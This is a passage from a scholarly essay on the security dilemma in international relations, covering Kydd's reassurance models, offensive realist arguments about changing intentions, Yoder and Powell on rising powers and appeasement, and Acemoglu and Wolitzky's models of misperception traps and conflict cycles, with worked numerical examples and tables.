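A peaceful state may also fail to cooperate because it can leave the burden to others. A weaker state can often enjoy the benefits of international institutions while a stronger one supports them. In the late nineteenth century, the United States kept its tariffs high while Britain upheld open trade. Yoder observes that Britain could not easily tell whether the Americans opposed the open trading system or were merely taking advantage of it.

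Kydd's domestic evidence partly avoids these difficulties. A government that wants to treat its minorities better benefits from doing so whether or not its foreign rival is greedy. It can therefore reform even when it barely trusts the rival, and it does not have to keep the reform small. But domestic policy is a less direct guide to a state's foreign aims than the weapons it buys or gives up.

### How many conflicts are tragic

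If security seekers can usually recognise one another, most conflicts should involve at least one greedy state. In the example based on Kydd's spiral model, only 8 percent of the pairs in which both sides armed consisted of two security seekers. But one frightened state can start a war alone, so conflicts that begin when just one side makes a mistake are worth counting too.

Suppose each state is greedy with probability 0.2 and misreads the other's type with probability 0.1. Every pair that includes a greedy state ends in conflict, and two security seekers fight if either mistakes the other for greedy.

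| | Error of 0.1 | Error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pairs that include a greedy state, all of which fight** | 36% | 36% |
| **Pairs of security seekers that fight by mistake** | 12% | 1.3% |
| **Share of all conflicts that are tragic** | 25% | 3% |

With the larger error, two security seekers have a 19 percent chance of fighting. Such pairs make up 64 percent of all pairs, which gives the 12 percent in the table. With the smaller error, tragic conflicts almost disappear.

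The tragic share of conflicts depends on how common greedy states are as well as on accuracy, and it can grow as greedy states become rarer. Suppose the error stays at 0.1 and security seekers attack if their mistrust is above one third, as in the basic game's running example. If 6 percent of states are greedy, a security seeker that takes its rival for greedy should have a mistrust of 36 percent, so it attacks. Conflict falls from 48 percent of pairs to 28 percent, but 59 percent of the conflicts are tragic because there are few greedy states to cause the others. If only 5 percent of states are greedy, the same security seeker's mistrust is 32 percent, and no security seeker attacks by mistake.

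Calibration does not prevent this, since a mistrust of 36 percent is above the limit even when it is accurate. Kydd's claim that tragic conflicts are a small share of the total therefore requires rational players and either good information or payoffs that make states willing to tolerate a good deal of mistrust.

The reassurance game gives some reason to expect good information. When 20 percent of states are greedy and states misread each other 10 percent of the time, a security seeker that mistakes its rival for greedy still sees a 31 percent chance that the rival is a security seeker. With that much trust on both sides, the stakes of a first round could be between 62 and 160 percent of those in the main round, which leaves plenty of room to test the rival before fighting. This comparison favors Kydd, because the reassurance game assumes that each side knows how far the other trusts it.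 A state that has misread its rival may not know how the rival has read it, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky's reply to Kydd is based on this kind of ignorance.

Kydd applied the argument to the start of the Cold War, which revisionist historians see as a tragic spiral between two security seekers. He sided with the traditional account, in which a security-seeking United States that was fairly trusting at first faced a suspicious Soviet Union that may have wanted to expand. But he also presented evidence that Soviet leaders did not believe the United States was a security seeker. The Soviet Union may therefore have been both greedy and afraid. Glaser takes this combination seriously, but simply counting conflicts as tragic or non-tragic hides it.

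## The case that intentions cannot be relied on because they can change

Kydd's two-round game assumes that a state with peaceful motives in the first round still has them in the second. Offensive realists think no great power can count on this, and that a state should take opportunities to gain power because a rival that is friendly now may be hostile later. Copeland (2003), in *A Realist critique of the English School*, traces the main division among realists to this point. Defensive realists worry mostly about misjudging a rival's present motives, and usually recommend cooperation because hard-line policies provoke opposition. Offensive realists worry mostly about a rival's future motives, which no gesture can reveal today.

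### Hidden motives, changing motives and changing constraints

In *The Gathering Storm*, Mearsheimer (2010) argues that China cannot rise peacefully. He makes three claims about intentions that are easy to confuse, though each needs a different reply.

One claim is that motives are hidden. Governments can count a rival's missiles, but they cannot directly observe its leaders' motives, and leaders sometimes lie. Experts still disagree about whether the Soviet Union wanted to dominate Eurasia, and about whether imperial Germany was mainly responsible for the First World War. Kydd's models deal with this kind of ignorance, and he argues that a state's actions can reveal motives that cannot be learned from its statements.

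Another claim is that motives change. Mearsheimer points out that nobody can know who will be running a country's foreign policy in five or ten years. Copeland adds that there may be a revolution, or that growing power may make the same leaders more ambitious. Rosato (2015), in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, thinks the difficulty of reading present intentions is minor compared with that of predicting future ones. The possibility of change is the offensive realists' best argument because even if a state proved beyond all doubt that it was a security seeker, the proof would not cover its next government.

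The remaining claim is that a state's constraints change even if its motives do not. In 2010 Mearsheimer thought China's mild behaviour towards its neighbours revealed little, because China was too weak to behave otherwise. Such a state may have been greedy all along and only later become able to act on its greed.

Rosato uses "intentions" to mean a state's plans about using force, not its underlying goals. He argues that even a known security seeker may plan to eliminate a rival to make itself safer. Intentions in this sense can change while the state's type stays the same, as they do in the basic game when mistrust rises past the limit.

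### How quickly trust wears off

Suppose a state has just proved that it is a security seeker, and that each year 3 percent of security seekers turn greedy. If its rival learns nothing more, the rival's trust after n years is 0.97ⁿ. In the running example, where g = 0.5 and l = 1, security seekers can keep the peace only if trust is at least two thirds. Trust falls below that level in the fourteenth year, so even conclusive proof of a state's motives eventually stops being enough to keep the peace.

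But greedy states can change too. The right-hand column below supposes that 12 percent of them become security seekers each year.

| Years since the proof | Trust if greedy states never reform | Trust if 12 percent reform each year |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 97% | 97% |
| **5** | 86% | 89% |
| **10** | 74% | 84% |
| **20** | 54% | 81% |
| **50** | 22% | 80% |

When states can change in both directions, the rival's trust settles at 80 percent, the long-run share of security seekers among all states. This is the trust it would place in a state it knew nothing about, and it is still sufficient for peace if greedy states are rare enough. The possibility of change makes old evidence less useful without being evidence of hostility.

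The rival will also see new evidence every year. Suppose again that greedy states never reform, but that half of them do something each year that gives them away. As long as the rival sees no such sign, its mistrust levels off at about 3 percent, however long ago the original proof was. If only one greedy state in ten gave itself away each year, mistrust would level off at 28 percent, just below the limit of one third, and if only one in twenty did, at 59 percent. Changing motives are therefore a serious threat to peace mainly when a state that has turned greedy can hide it for many years.

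The chance that a state's intentions will change also varies from year to year, and governments can partly foresee it. Mattes (2023), in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, discusses a book with Ashley Leeds which suggests that democracies' foreign policies are steadier than most people think, even when a new leader is very different from the last. *Same as the Old Boss?* argues that some changes of leader are more dangerous than others, including those that bring in a democratic leader with no ties to the coalition that supported the previous one. The danger then comes less from greed than from bluffing, since a new leader has a reputation to make and may exaggerate how willing the country is to fight. Either way, a rival can become more watchful when such a change is coming, instead of treating every year as equally risky.

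Mearsheimer relies on this sort of continuity himself. He writes that China's leaders cannot know who will direct American policy or what those people will want. He then observes that every American president since the Cold War has been committed to keeping the country in first place, and concludes that the United States will probably go to great lengths to stop China from becoming too powerful. This inference is reasonable, but it uses past leaders' behaviour to predict that of future ones.

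### From "uncertain" to "assume the worst"

States that are uncertain about a rival's future can respond to the mere possibility of an attack or to its probability, a distinction Brooks makes in *Dueling Realisms* (1997). He attributes the first view to neorealists, a group that includes Mearsheimer and draws on Kenneth Waltz's theory that the lack of a world government shapes how states behave. On this view, a rational state always prepares for the worst.

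Brooks finds three reasons in neorealist writing for reasoning from the worst case: losing a war can destroy a state, a rival's intentions may be "benign one day and malign the next", and a state can rely only on its own defences. He accepts that these reasons make worst-case reasoning understandable but denies that they make it compulsory. A state could face all of them and still decide that an attack was too unlikely to justify the expense of constant readiness. So the lack of a world government leads to the neorealists' predictions only if states are also assumed to be extremely fearful. Brooks finds it ironic that neorealists criticise older realists for explaining conflict by human aggressiveness, then rely on human fearfulness in much the same way. He leaves open whether real states do reason from the worst case.

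Worst-case reasoning can also defeat its own purpose. Military strength depends in the long run on the economy, and heavy military spending every year may weaken that economy. Brooks cites North Korea as a state that has put readiness far ahead of economic growth.

The size of the loss matters as much as its likelihood. Suppose a state can choose between restraint and permanent rivalry. Peace is worth 1 a year, rivalry is worth 0, and a state that shows restraint in the year its rival turns greedy loses l. If the yearly chance of such a turn is h, this is the basic game with g set at 0, so restraint is better for that year if h is below 1/(1 + l). That limit is 50 percent if l is 1, 9 percent if l is 10, and 1 percent if l is 100. A 3 percent chance of a turn therefore justifies permanent rivalry only if being caught unprepared would be worse than losing about 32 years of peace.

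Offensive realists can answer that a state which loses its independence loses everything, so no number of peaceful years could make up for it. But permanent rivalry can also destroy a state, so assuming the worst about the rival does not settle the choice. Suppose a rival has a 3 percent chance of turning greedy each year and, if it does, a 20 percent chance of conquering the state before it rearms. Restraint then carries a 0.6 percent risk of conquest each year. If an arms race carried a 1 percent yearly risk of an equally disastrous war, a state that cared only about survival should choose restraint. It should arm if a safer arms race or its own greater vulnerability made restraint the riskier choice.

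Mearsheimer and Rosato give a more radical reply in *How States Think* (2023). They argue that calculating with probabilities works where reliable data are abundant, and that international politics lacks such data, in a passage quoted in Law & Liberty's review, *Adding Aristotle to Foreign Policy*. Another review, the Mises Institute's *The Unknown Reasoner*, traces the argument to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, who distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they have no basis for calculating them. If Mearsheimer and Rosato are right, a state has no sound estimate of the chance that its rival will turn greedy, and so no probability to put into Bayes' rule.

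This would undermine Kydd's models, but it would not support worst-case reasoning either, because a government that cannot estimate the chance of betrayal also cannot estimate the chance that an arms race will end in war. Mearsheimer and Rosato propose that a policy is rational if it rests on a credible theory and results from real discussion among policymakers. The Mises Institute's reviewer complains that this is a low bar, since they count even the theory behind NATO's expansion as credible, though Mearsheimer fiercely criticized that policy. A government that trusted its rival because it found Kydd's theory convincing could probably pass the same test.

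Rosato's book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) examines five historical cases in which great powers seem most likely to have trusted each other, including relations between Russia and Germany under Bismarck and between Britain and the United States around 1900. According to a review by Irfan (2023), Rosato found that in all five the governments remained very uncertain about each other's intentions. He attributes Britain's decision to stop competing with the United States to a shortage of resources, not to trust. Although this is good evidence that certainty is rare, it does little to show that uncertain states must compete. Britain could not rule out a hostile America, yet it used its limited forces against nearer and more pressing dangers, much as a state weighing probabilities would.

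### Why a rising power's cooperation is weak evidence

A state that turned greedy would be most likely to hide it while growing stronger. Yoder develops this point in his 2026 article and identifies three obstacles to reassurance that earlier models mostly assumed away.

The first obstacle is the shift in power, which would have given even a hostile China reason to cooperate in the early 2000s. The rival of a rising state needs to know that state's motives early, while there is still time to slow its growth, but that is when the state's behaviour reveals least about them. A declining state's motives are less of a puzzle, because it probably showed them when it was at its strongest and had least to fear. (For threats, the effect is reversed. A rising state that is willing to fight today will be more willing when it is stronger, so its threats are easier to believe.)

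The second obstacle is that reassuring acts require sacrifices from honest states too. Yoder compares two ways to make a message credible. A state can tie its hands, by ensuring that it will suffer if it breaks its word, or sink costs, by giving something up at once. Tying hands takes nothing from a state that intends to keep its word, and public threats work this way. Yoder finds few reassuring acts that do, because leaders can stake their own reputations on a promise but not those of their successors, and reassurance has to last for decades. Most reassuring acts therefore involve a sacrifice. An arms-control agreement, for instance, shows peaceful motives only if it favours the other side, because a greedy state would willingly sign one that favoured itself. A security seeker may refuse to sign an agreement that favours the other side because it has its own safety to protect.

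A numerical example shows how these obstacles combine. Suppose a state believes there is an 80 percent chance that its rival is trustworthy, and then watches whether the rival cooperates.

| Situation | Security seekers that cooperate | Greedy states that cooperate | Trust after cooperation | Trust after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival at full strength** | 95% | 30% | 93% | 22% |
| **Rival weak but rising** | 95% | 90% | 81% | 67% |
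| **Rising, and cooperation is costly** | 70% | 65% | 81% | 77% |

When the rival is at full strength, the state can judge its motives almost with certainty from its behaviour. When the rival is weak but rising, cooperation raises the state's trust by only one point, though refusal still lowers it. If cooperating also requires a sacrifice, many security seekers refuse, so the state learns almost nothing from either choice.

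Yoder's third obstacle is that an observer often cannot tell which issue an act is about. China's claims in the South China Sea might reflect a desire for natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping, or territory that it considers part of its national identity. The United States cares a great deal about shipping and the military balance and very little about the islands themselves. China's pressure there is a serious warning if it wants control of the sea lanes, but if it wants the islands for their own sake, the pressure does not show how it will behave on the issues that matter to Americans. The observer has to infer from one act both what the rival wants on an issue and how much it cares about that issue compared with others.

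A hostile state will take advantage of this ambiguity. In the 1930s, Nazi Germany reassured other governments by claiming that it wanted only to unite ethnic Germans. The ambiguity can also make a compatible state look hostile. In the late nineteenth century, the United States quarrelled with Britain over several matters in the Western Hemisphere that were far more important to Americans than to the British. As American power grew, these disputes ended in the United States' favour, and the two countries turned out to want much the same things elsewhere. Yoder thinks something similar could happen with China once it has settled its regional disputes, but that this is very hard to know in advance.

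A greedy state gives up a lot by postponing its aims if it cares mainly about the near future, but little if it is patient. Haynes, in *A Question of Costliness*, shows that a state which doesn't know how far ahead its rival is looking therefore has trouble judging how much the rival gave up by acting friendly, and so how much the act reveals about its motives. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro conclude that great power also makes a state's assurances harder to believe, and that strong states need a reputation for restraint. A rising state has trouble earning that reputation in advance, because others give little weight to restraint shown while it is weak.

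Yoder concludes that reassurance is systematically harder than showing determination, but not impossible. His argument also supports offensive realists less than they would like. If a rising state's good behaviour is weak evidence, an observer should keep roughly the same level of trust as before, which was 80 percent in the table above. Mearsheimer's observation that a weak China had little opportunity to misbehave is a reason to ignore its good behaviour, not to count it against China.

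### Making concessions to a rival that is growing stronger

A declining state cannot wait indefinitely for better evidence of a rising state's aims, because it grows weaker as it waits. *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) models the declining state's choice, using Britain's position in the 1930s as the example. The declining state would rather satisfy the rising state than fight if the rising state's aims are limited, but would rather fight, and as early as possible, if they are unlimited. Standing firm early lets it fight from a stronger position but raises the chance that the war is unnecessary.

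Suppose the declining state initially sees a 50 percent chance that its rival's aims are unlimited. Each concession satisfies half of the rivals with limited aims, who then stop asking for more, while rivals with unlimited aims always ask for more. The declining state's chance of winning a war falls by five percentage points with each round.

| Demand | Chance that the rival's aims are unlimited | Chance of winning a war |
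|---|---|---|
| **First** | 50% | 60% |
| **Second** | 67% | 55% |
| **Third** | 80% | 50% |
| **Fourth** | 89% | 45% |

If the declining state fights over the first demand, there is an even chance that it could have avoided the war by giving way. If it waits until the fourth, it can be fairly sure that war is necessary but will probably lose. Powell finds that in equilibrium the state generally makes a series of concessions. A policy that looks weak or naive can therefore be a rational way to deal with uncertainty. A state that assumed the worst would fight at once and accept the highest chance of an unnecessary war.

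Ripsman and Levy (2008) explain Britain's concessions differently, in a way that would make the concessions poor evidence for Powell's model. In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, they argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent a war in the end. British leaders believed that Germany was already ahead when it sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and that British rearmament would reverse this by the end of the decade. On this account, Britain had little doubt about Germany's motives and expected its relative strength to grow, whereas Powell's declining state is unsure of its rival's motives and is becoming relatively weaker. Both would make concessions, so the concessions alone cannot show which kind of state Britain was.

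States may also appease a rival for reasons unrelated to that rival's motives. Treisman (2004) studies a state that faces several challengers and lacks the resources to fight them all. Giving way to one may save what it needs to deter the others. He cites successful appeasement by imperial Britain and contrasts it with Spain under Philip IV, which tried and failed to build a reputation for never giving way.

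### How limited opposition can make signals clearer

Powell's declining state chooses between giving way and fighting. With options in between, it can also change what a greedy rival gains by pretending not to be greedy, rather than only wait for information. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* considers one such option, limited containment, in which the declining state opposes its rival's growth to some extent whether or not the rival cooperates.

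Suppose a greedy rising state could take something worth 2 now, or behave well, grow stronger and take something worth 5 later. It will behave well. If limited containment cuts the later gain to 1.5 without changing what the state could take now, it will take the 2 and reveal that it is greedy. A security seeker doesn't want to take anything, so it will keep cooperating, and its cooperation becomes good evidence of its motives. Containment leaves security seekers worse off, but it may spare them a preventive war.

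In his 2026 article, Yoder suggests that a declining state could also do the opposite and withdraw from a region. The rising state would then have less reason to behave well there, so its behavior would be a better guide to what it wants. This is a gamble, since a greedy state may keep what it takes, and it makes most sense where the declining state has little to lose.

In *Putting Yourself Out There*, Schram and Yoder model a rising state and a declining state that each choose from a range of actions. The rising state first decides how much to change the status quo at the other's expense, which determines how much power it will gain. The declining state can then do nothing, start a full-scale war, or choose something in between, which they call "hassling". Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, defines hassling as low-level conflict that slows a rival's growth.

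In Schram and Yoder's model, the option of hassling, or low-level conflict, prevents full-scale war and makes reassurance possible, although policymakers usually regard such conflict as dangerous because it might escalate. The declining state no longer has to choose between accepting the whole shift in power and going to war to stop it. A rising state with compatible aims can show them by making few changes or none. The declining state is sometimes better off when its rival is able to make costly bids for power, because a rival that could make such a bid and doesn't reveals something about its aims.

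These results directly challenge the offensive realists' prediction. Schram and Yoder conclude that, contrary to prominent arguments, uncertainty need not cause frequent preventive wars against rising states with no hostile aims. But limited conflict helps less if one side doesn't know how well the other can wage it. In Schram's 2020 model, the rising state does not know its rival's ability to hassle, so it cannot tell how fast it can grow without provoking a response. He finds that a greater ability to hassle can then lead to worse outcomes.

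### When a state's motives depend on how others treat it

Limited containment assumes that opposition reveals a rival's motives without altering them. Yoder and Haynes (2025), in *Endogenous Preferences, Credible Signaling, and the Security Dilemma*, drop this assumption. In their model, one state's actions can change whether the other wants to cooperate, for instance by influencing its identity or domestic institutions. Motives still change, as offensive realists insist, but in response to the other state's actions rather than at random.

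If restraint can change a rival's motives, a security seeker has a new reason to take risks. In the running example, with a mistrust of 0.4, restraint yields 0.2 and aggression yields 0.3, so a security seeker attacks. Now suppose that restraint also has a one-in-four chance of turning a greedy rival into a security seeker. Since 40 percent of rivals are greedy, restraint converts a rival 10 percent of the time. This makes up for the lost 0.1 if a converted rival is worth at least 1, the value of a single round of peace. In models with fixed types, bad behaviour is only evidence that a rival may be greedy. When motives can change, Yoder and Haynes find that a benign state may even continue to cooperate after its rival has behaved badly, in the hope of improving the rival's motives.

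The paper relates its results to the debate over "engagement", the American policy of cooperating with China in the hope of influencing how it developed. If the policy had a reasonable chance of changing China's aims, it could have been a good bet even though it failed. In that case, China's later assertiveness would not prove that the policy was naive, though critics often treat it as proof. The model cannot be used to determine whether the chance was reasonable, because that depends on facts about China.

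Yoder and Haynes also find new ways for two benign states to end up in conflict. To illustrate, suppose a state's mistrust of its rival is 40 percent, and that 30 percent of security seekers turn greedy when others treat them as enemies. If the state arms, it should raise its mistrust to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 58 percent, before it has seen the rival do anything. Each estimate is correct at the time. In Kydd's spiral, a buildup frightens a rival whose motives stay the same. When motives respond to treatment, a buildup can make a peaceful rival greedy, so a state that assumes the worst may help to bring it about. Limited containment carries the same danger because it can make a rising state's motives worse while making them easier to read.

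## Whether learning ends a spiral or makes it permanent

Kydd expects rational states to learn from each other's behaviour and, in most cases, find out whether they have anything to fear. His models, like most so far, assume that a state sees what its rival does and is unsure only about the reasons. Acemoglu and Wolitzky drop this assumption. In their models, one side sometimes sees aggression when the other has shown restraint (misperception), and the other side may not find out about the mistake (misunderstanding). Two security seekers may then learn to trust each other permanently, fight forever, or alternate between peace and conflict. The outcome depends on who knows about the mistakes and how far back each side remembers.

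Such mistakes are easy to make. A local commander may go further than his government wanted, or the two sides may disagree about what counts as normal. When the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, most Americans thought it was consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suspect that misperceptions are more common where military activity is hard to observe, as in cyber operations, but they admit that this part of the theory has the weakest evidence.

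### Why moving in turn can help

In the sequential game, country A chooses between restraint and aggression, and country B sees A's act before choosing. The payoffs are the same as in the basic game. B misreads restraint as aggression with probability p, but always sees aggression correctly. When B sees restraint, it therefore knows that A is a security seeker, and a security-seeking B will respond with restraint.

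Now suppose B sees aggression in the running example (g = 0.5 and l = 1), with a mistrust of 0.2 on both sides and p = 0.1. A greedy A always looks aggressive, and a security-seeking A looks aggressive one time in ten, so B's mistrust rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.71. This is above one third, the limit in the basic game, so B fights.

A can foresee this. If A holds back, it gets 1 if B is a security seeker and reads the act correctly, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − μ), where μ is A's mistrust. Otherwise it loses l. If A attacks, B fights back and A gets 0. Holding back is at least as good if

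(1 − p)(1 − μ) ≥ l/(1 + l),

which rearranges to

μ ≤ 1 − l/((1 − p)(1 + l)).

In the running example, the limit on mistrust is 0.44 when the countries move in turn, compared with one third in the basic game, where they move at the same time. Two security seekers with a mistrust of 0.4 would be certain to fight in the basic game. If they move in turn, A holds back, and they keep the peace nine times in ten.

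The first-strike advantage, g, no longer appears in the formula because B can see an attack and respond, so A gains nothing by going first. If both countries moved at once, A might catch a restrained B off guard. Moving in turn does add the risk that B misreads A's restraint. With equal mistrust on both sides, the benefit of moving in turn outweighs this risk if p is below g/(1 + l), which is 0.25 here.

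Moving in turn also removes a second cause of conflict. In the basic game, two security seekers could fight at any level of mistrust simply because each expected the other to. In the sequential game, this cannot happen if A's mistrust is below the limit, because even if B expects an attack, A can hold back and will probably change B's mind.

More accurate observation doesn't always make peace more likely. With a mistrust of 0.2, the outcome for two security seekers changes with p as follows:

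| Chance of misreading restraint | What two security seekers do |
|---|---|
| **Below 37.5%** | A holds back, and B fights only if it misreads A |
| **37.5% to 50%** | A attacks and B fights back |
| **Above 50%** | Peace is possible again, because B ignores alarming readings |

In the middle range, B's information is good enough for B to act on but wrong too often for A to risk holding back. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit this "so-so signals are worst" effect to Fearon's 2020 working paper *Coups, Police Shootings, and Nuclear War*.

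### When both sides know about a mistake

The two countries now play this game repeatedly, with A moving first in odd-numbered periods and B in even-numbered ones. Their types never change, and each misreading is independent of the others. Each country cares only about the current period, and the results depend heavily on this assumption.

In the first version, both countries learn how each read the other's acts. Suppose both are security seekers and B misreads A's restraint in the first period. B's mistrust rises to 0.71, so B attacks when it moves first in the second period. But A knows about the misreading and realises that B would now attack whatever B's type. A therefore learns nothing from the attack, and its mistrust stays at 0.2. In the third period A is willing to hold back again.

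This time B has a 90 percent chance of reading A correctly. If it does, it knows that A is a security seeker, and from then on it holds back whenever it moves first. Once A has also read one of B's acts correctly, later misreadings do no harm, because neither country suspects the other of greed any longer. If B keeps misreading A, A keeps trying, and the chance of three misreadings in a row is one in a thousand. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove in general that two security seekers reach lasting peace in this version with probability 1.

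Frequent mistakes need not prevent peace if both sides recognise them. The country that caused the alarm can discount the hostile response and keep showing restraint until the other side notices it.

### When a mistake stays hidden

In the second version, only the country that observes an act knows how it read it. The same misreading in the first period now leads to a different result:

| Period | What happens | A's mistrust afterwards | B's mistrust afterwards |
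|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | A holds back, but B sees aggression | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| **2** | B moves first and attacks | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| **3** | A moves first and attacks | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| **4 onwards** | Both attack in every period | 0.57 | 0.71 |

When A sees the attack in the second period, it considers three explanations: B is greedy, B misread A's restraint in the first period, or A is misreading B's restraint now. A security-seeking B would look aggressive for one of the last two reasons 19 percent of the time. A's mistrust therefore rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.19), or 0.57. This is above the limit of 0.44, so A attacks in the third period.

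B learns nothing from that attack, because it knows that either type of A would have responded the same way to B's attack in the second period. From here on, both types of each country would attack in every period, so neither country can learn anything from further attacks. Both reasoned perfectly, but their learning has stopped while they are still wrong about each other. A still thinks there is a 43 percent chance that B is a security seeker, and it will never see anything that could raise this probability.

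Two security seekers end up in permanent conflict only if B misreads A's first act. If B reads it correctly, B is permanently sure of A's motives and will hold back whenever it moves first. A may misread B for a while, but it will eventually recognize B's restraint. In the running example, the chance of a misreading in the first period, and so of permanent conflict, is 10 percent.

As in Kydd's spiral, a trap needs mistrust to start fairly high. If only one country in twenty is greedy, an alarming act raises B's mistrust to 0.34, which is low enough for B to hold back at its next turn. But this protection disappears if misreadings become rarer. With p = 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same act would raise B's mistrust to 0.84, because B would have less reason to think it had misread the act.

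This version is consistent with Kydd's claim that tragic conflicts are a small share of the total. With a mistrust of 0.2, 36 percent of pairs include a greedy country and fight forever. Another 6.4 percent are two security seekers trapped in conflict, so about 15 percent of permanent conflicts are tragic. If misreadings fall from one in ten to one in a hundred, this share falls below 2 percent.

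The economists Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti (2013) had already found a similar trap in *War Signals*, which models two ethnic groups that trade in peacetime. Trade requires both sides to invest, neither sees the other's investment clearly, and one group is unsure how willing the other is to cooperate. A group that starts a war disrupts trade, which suggests that it was not very willing to cooperate. Each generation passes its beliefs on to the next, so every war makes another more likely. *War Signals* shows that even an accidental war can permanently destroy trust. The proof again depends on the willing and unwilling types behaving alike. Once both would go to war, the doubtful group learns nothing from another war.

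### When memories are short

In the third version, misreadings are still hidden, and each country remembers only the other's last opening move. In *Cycles of Conflict*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) interpret this as a series of generations, each inheriting peace or conflict without knowing how it began.

Suppose a new generation sees aggression. If the relationship is only one period old, there has been one chance for a misreading, so the aggression is strong evidence of greed. If the relationship is several periods old, there have been several chances, and any one of them would have started a conflict that was still going on. The longer the countries have had to stumble into conflict, the less the conflict says about either of them:

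| Periods in which a misreading could have started the conflict | Chance that security seekers would be in conflict | Mistrust after seeing aggression | Next opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10% | 0.71 | Attack |
| **2** | 19% | 0.57 | Attack |
| **3** | 27% | 0.48 | Attack |
| **4** | 34% | 0.42 | Hold back |

After four periods, mistrust falls below the limit of 0.44, and a security seeker tries restraint even though its neighbour has just looked aggressive. This gives both countries a fresh start, but the next misreading begins a new conflict, and the pattern repeats every four periods. A conflict cannot be permanent because the countries would eventually learn nothing from it about each other's motives. Mistrust would then return to its original level of 0.2, at which a security seeker holds back.

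The regular four-period cycle is artificial because it requires everyone to know the date. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that conflicts end at random if people don't know it. In the running example, a security seeker that sees aggression would then try restraint about a quarter of the time, and the two countries would spend 31 percent of periods in conflict. They also show that fresh starts keep occurring if each generation remembers any fixed number of past acts, however large.

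The most surprising result is that rarer misreadings hardly reduce the total amount of conflict. For two security seekers with a mistrust of 0.2:

| Chance of misreading restraint | Periods between fresh starts | Share of periods in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 4 | 23% |
| **1%** | 30 | 14% |
| **0.1%** | 289 | 13% |

If misreadings almost never happen, an aggressive act is very strong evidence of greed, so many generations pass before people find it plausible that somebody made a mistake. Conflicts therefore start less often but last longer, and they always take up at least 13 percent of all periods.

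The disagreement with Kydd is real here. If every pair that includes a greedy country is always in conflict, tragic conflict makes up 29 percent of all conflict when p is 10 percent, and that share falls only to 19 percent as misreadings disappear. Kydd is still right that most conflict in this example involves a greedy country, but that depends on the payoffs. If being caught off guard is four times as bad (l = 4) and one country in twenty is greedy, about half of all conflict is tragic, however rare misreadings become.

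Forgetting ends each conflict but increases the total time spent fighting. In the running example, two security seekers with full memory have a 10 percent chance of fighting for ever and otherwise settle into peace. With short memories, they spend 23 percent of periods in conflict, because each generation also forgets the evidence that its neighbour was peaceful.

These results suggest that a mediator who only makes misreadings rarer may achieve little, because the remaining conflicts last longer. Reducing mistrust as well is more effective. At a mistrust of 0.05, the share of periods in conflict falls below 3 percent as misreadings disappear. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think international organisations may help most by letting countries recognise each other's misperceptions. That would turn the second or third version into the first, in which security seekers always reach peace eventually. Acemoglu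 and Wolitzky add that removing all misunderstanding may be very difficult.

### What happens if countries care about the future

Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that countries care only about the current period so that none of them will hold back as an experiment. This assumption matters most for the permanent trap. In the table above, A has a mistrust of 0.57 when it decides to attack in the third period. Holding back would lower its payoff in that period by an average of 0.22, but would have a 39 percent chance of showing a security-seeking B that A is peaceful, which could restore peace for good. The experiment would be worthwhile if A placed almost full weight on just one further period of peace. B is more suspicious, so it would need to value about two further periods.

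A country that looks ahead even a little should therefore try to escape, so the trap in this example would not last. Acemoglu and Wolitzky discuss such an escape as a kind of leadership. Their example is Nelson Mandela, who helped to reassure white South Africans at the 1995 Rugby World Cup by wearing the Springbok jersey, which had been a symbol of apartheid. Such a leader may care more about the future than others do, or may find an act that is especially hard to misread.

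However, the escape also depends on the assumption that aggression never looks like restraint. If it sometimes does, and B expects both types of A to attack, B will respond to a single act of restraint by assuming that it misread an attack. A then gains nothing by holding back, however much it cares about the future. In *War Signals*, misreadings occur in both directions, and the trap survives. Errors in both directions can also reduce the benefit of moving in turn. If payoffs depend on what the other side actually did, there may again be an equilibrium in which security seekers fight because they expect to. Relaxing only the assumption about impatience makes peace easier, but this may not hold if aggression can also look like restraint.

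The cycles are less sensitive to these assumptions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky report that the equilibrium stays essentially the same even if a greedy country's actions can look restrained. Cycles also persist in at least one equilibrium when people care about future members of their own group.

*Arms Races and War*, a Copenhagen doctoral thesis (Balsgaard 2016), examines patience separately, in a model without misreadings. Countries repeatedly play Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race game, in which they differ in their cost of building weapons. Each country holds back until somebody builds. From then on, every country that would rather arm than be caught unarmed builds in every period. If the next period matters more than half as much as the present one, no security seeker builds first, and even some greedy countries hold back for fear of starting a race. In the earlier example with a harm of 0.8,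 fear led 20 percent of countries to build when they met only once. If each period matters 90 percent as much as the one before, only 1.5 percent build in the first period, and all of them are greedy.

Patience can therefore help security seekers recognise one another and also give greedy countries a reason to show restraint. But it also means that having more pacifists, who would never build, makes others more likely to build, because a greedy country is less likely to face retaliation. Balsgaard uses the model to explain why only nine countries had nuclear weapons in 2015, although forecasters in the 1960s had expected 15 to 25 by the end of the 1970s. The model fits this fact, but so do explanations based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty or domestic politics.

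The threat to arm forever, which keeps the peace in the thesis, would be dangerous if countries could misread each other. If each of two countries had a 1 percent chance every year of mistaking the other's restraint for a buildup and arming forever in response, they would have only a 37 percent chance of still being at peace after 50 years. In the hidden-mistake game, one correct reading at the start protected two security seekers permanently, but under this threat they would remain at risk every year. Patient countries that sometimes misread each other would need a milder response that ends after a while or lets the other side explain itself.

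### Evidence from civil wars

Civil wars often recur. Rohner (2022), in *The Economics of Conflict and Peace*, reports that 68 percent of civil conflict outbreaks in the second half of the twentieth century occurred in countries that had several wars. Traps, cycles, lasting poverty, or a group that really is greedy would each produce this pattern.

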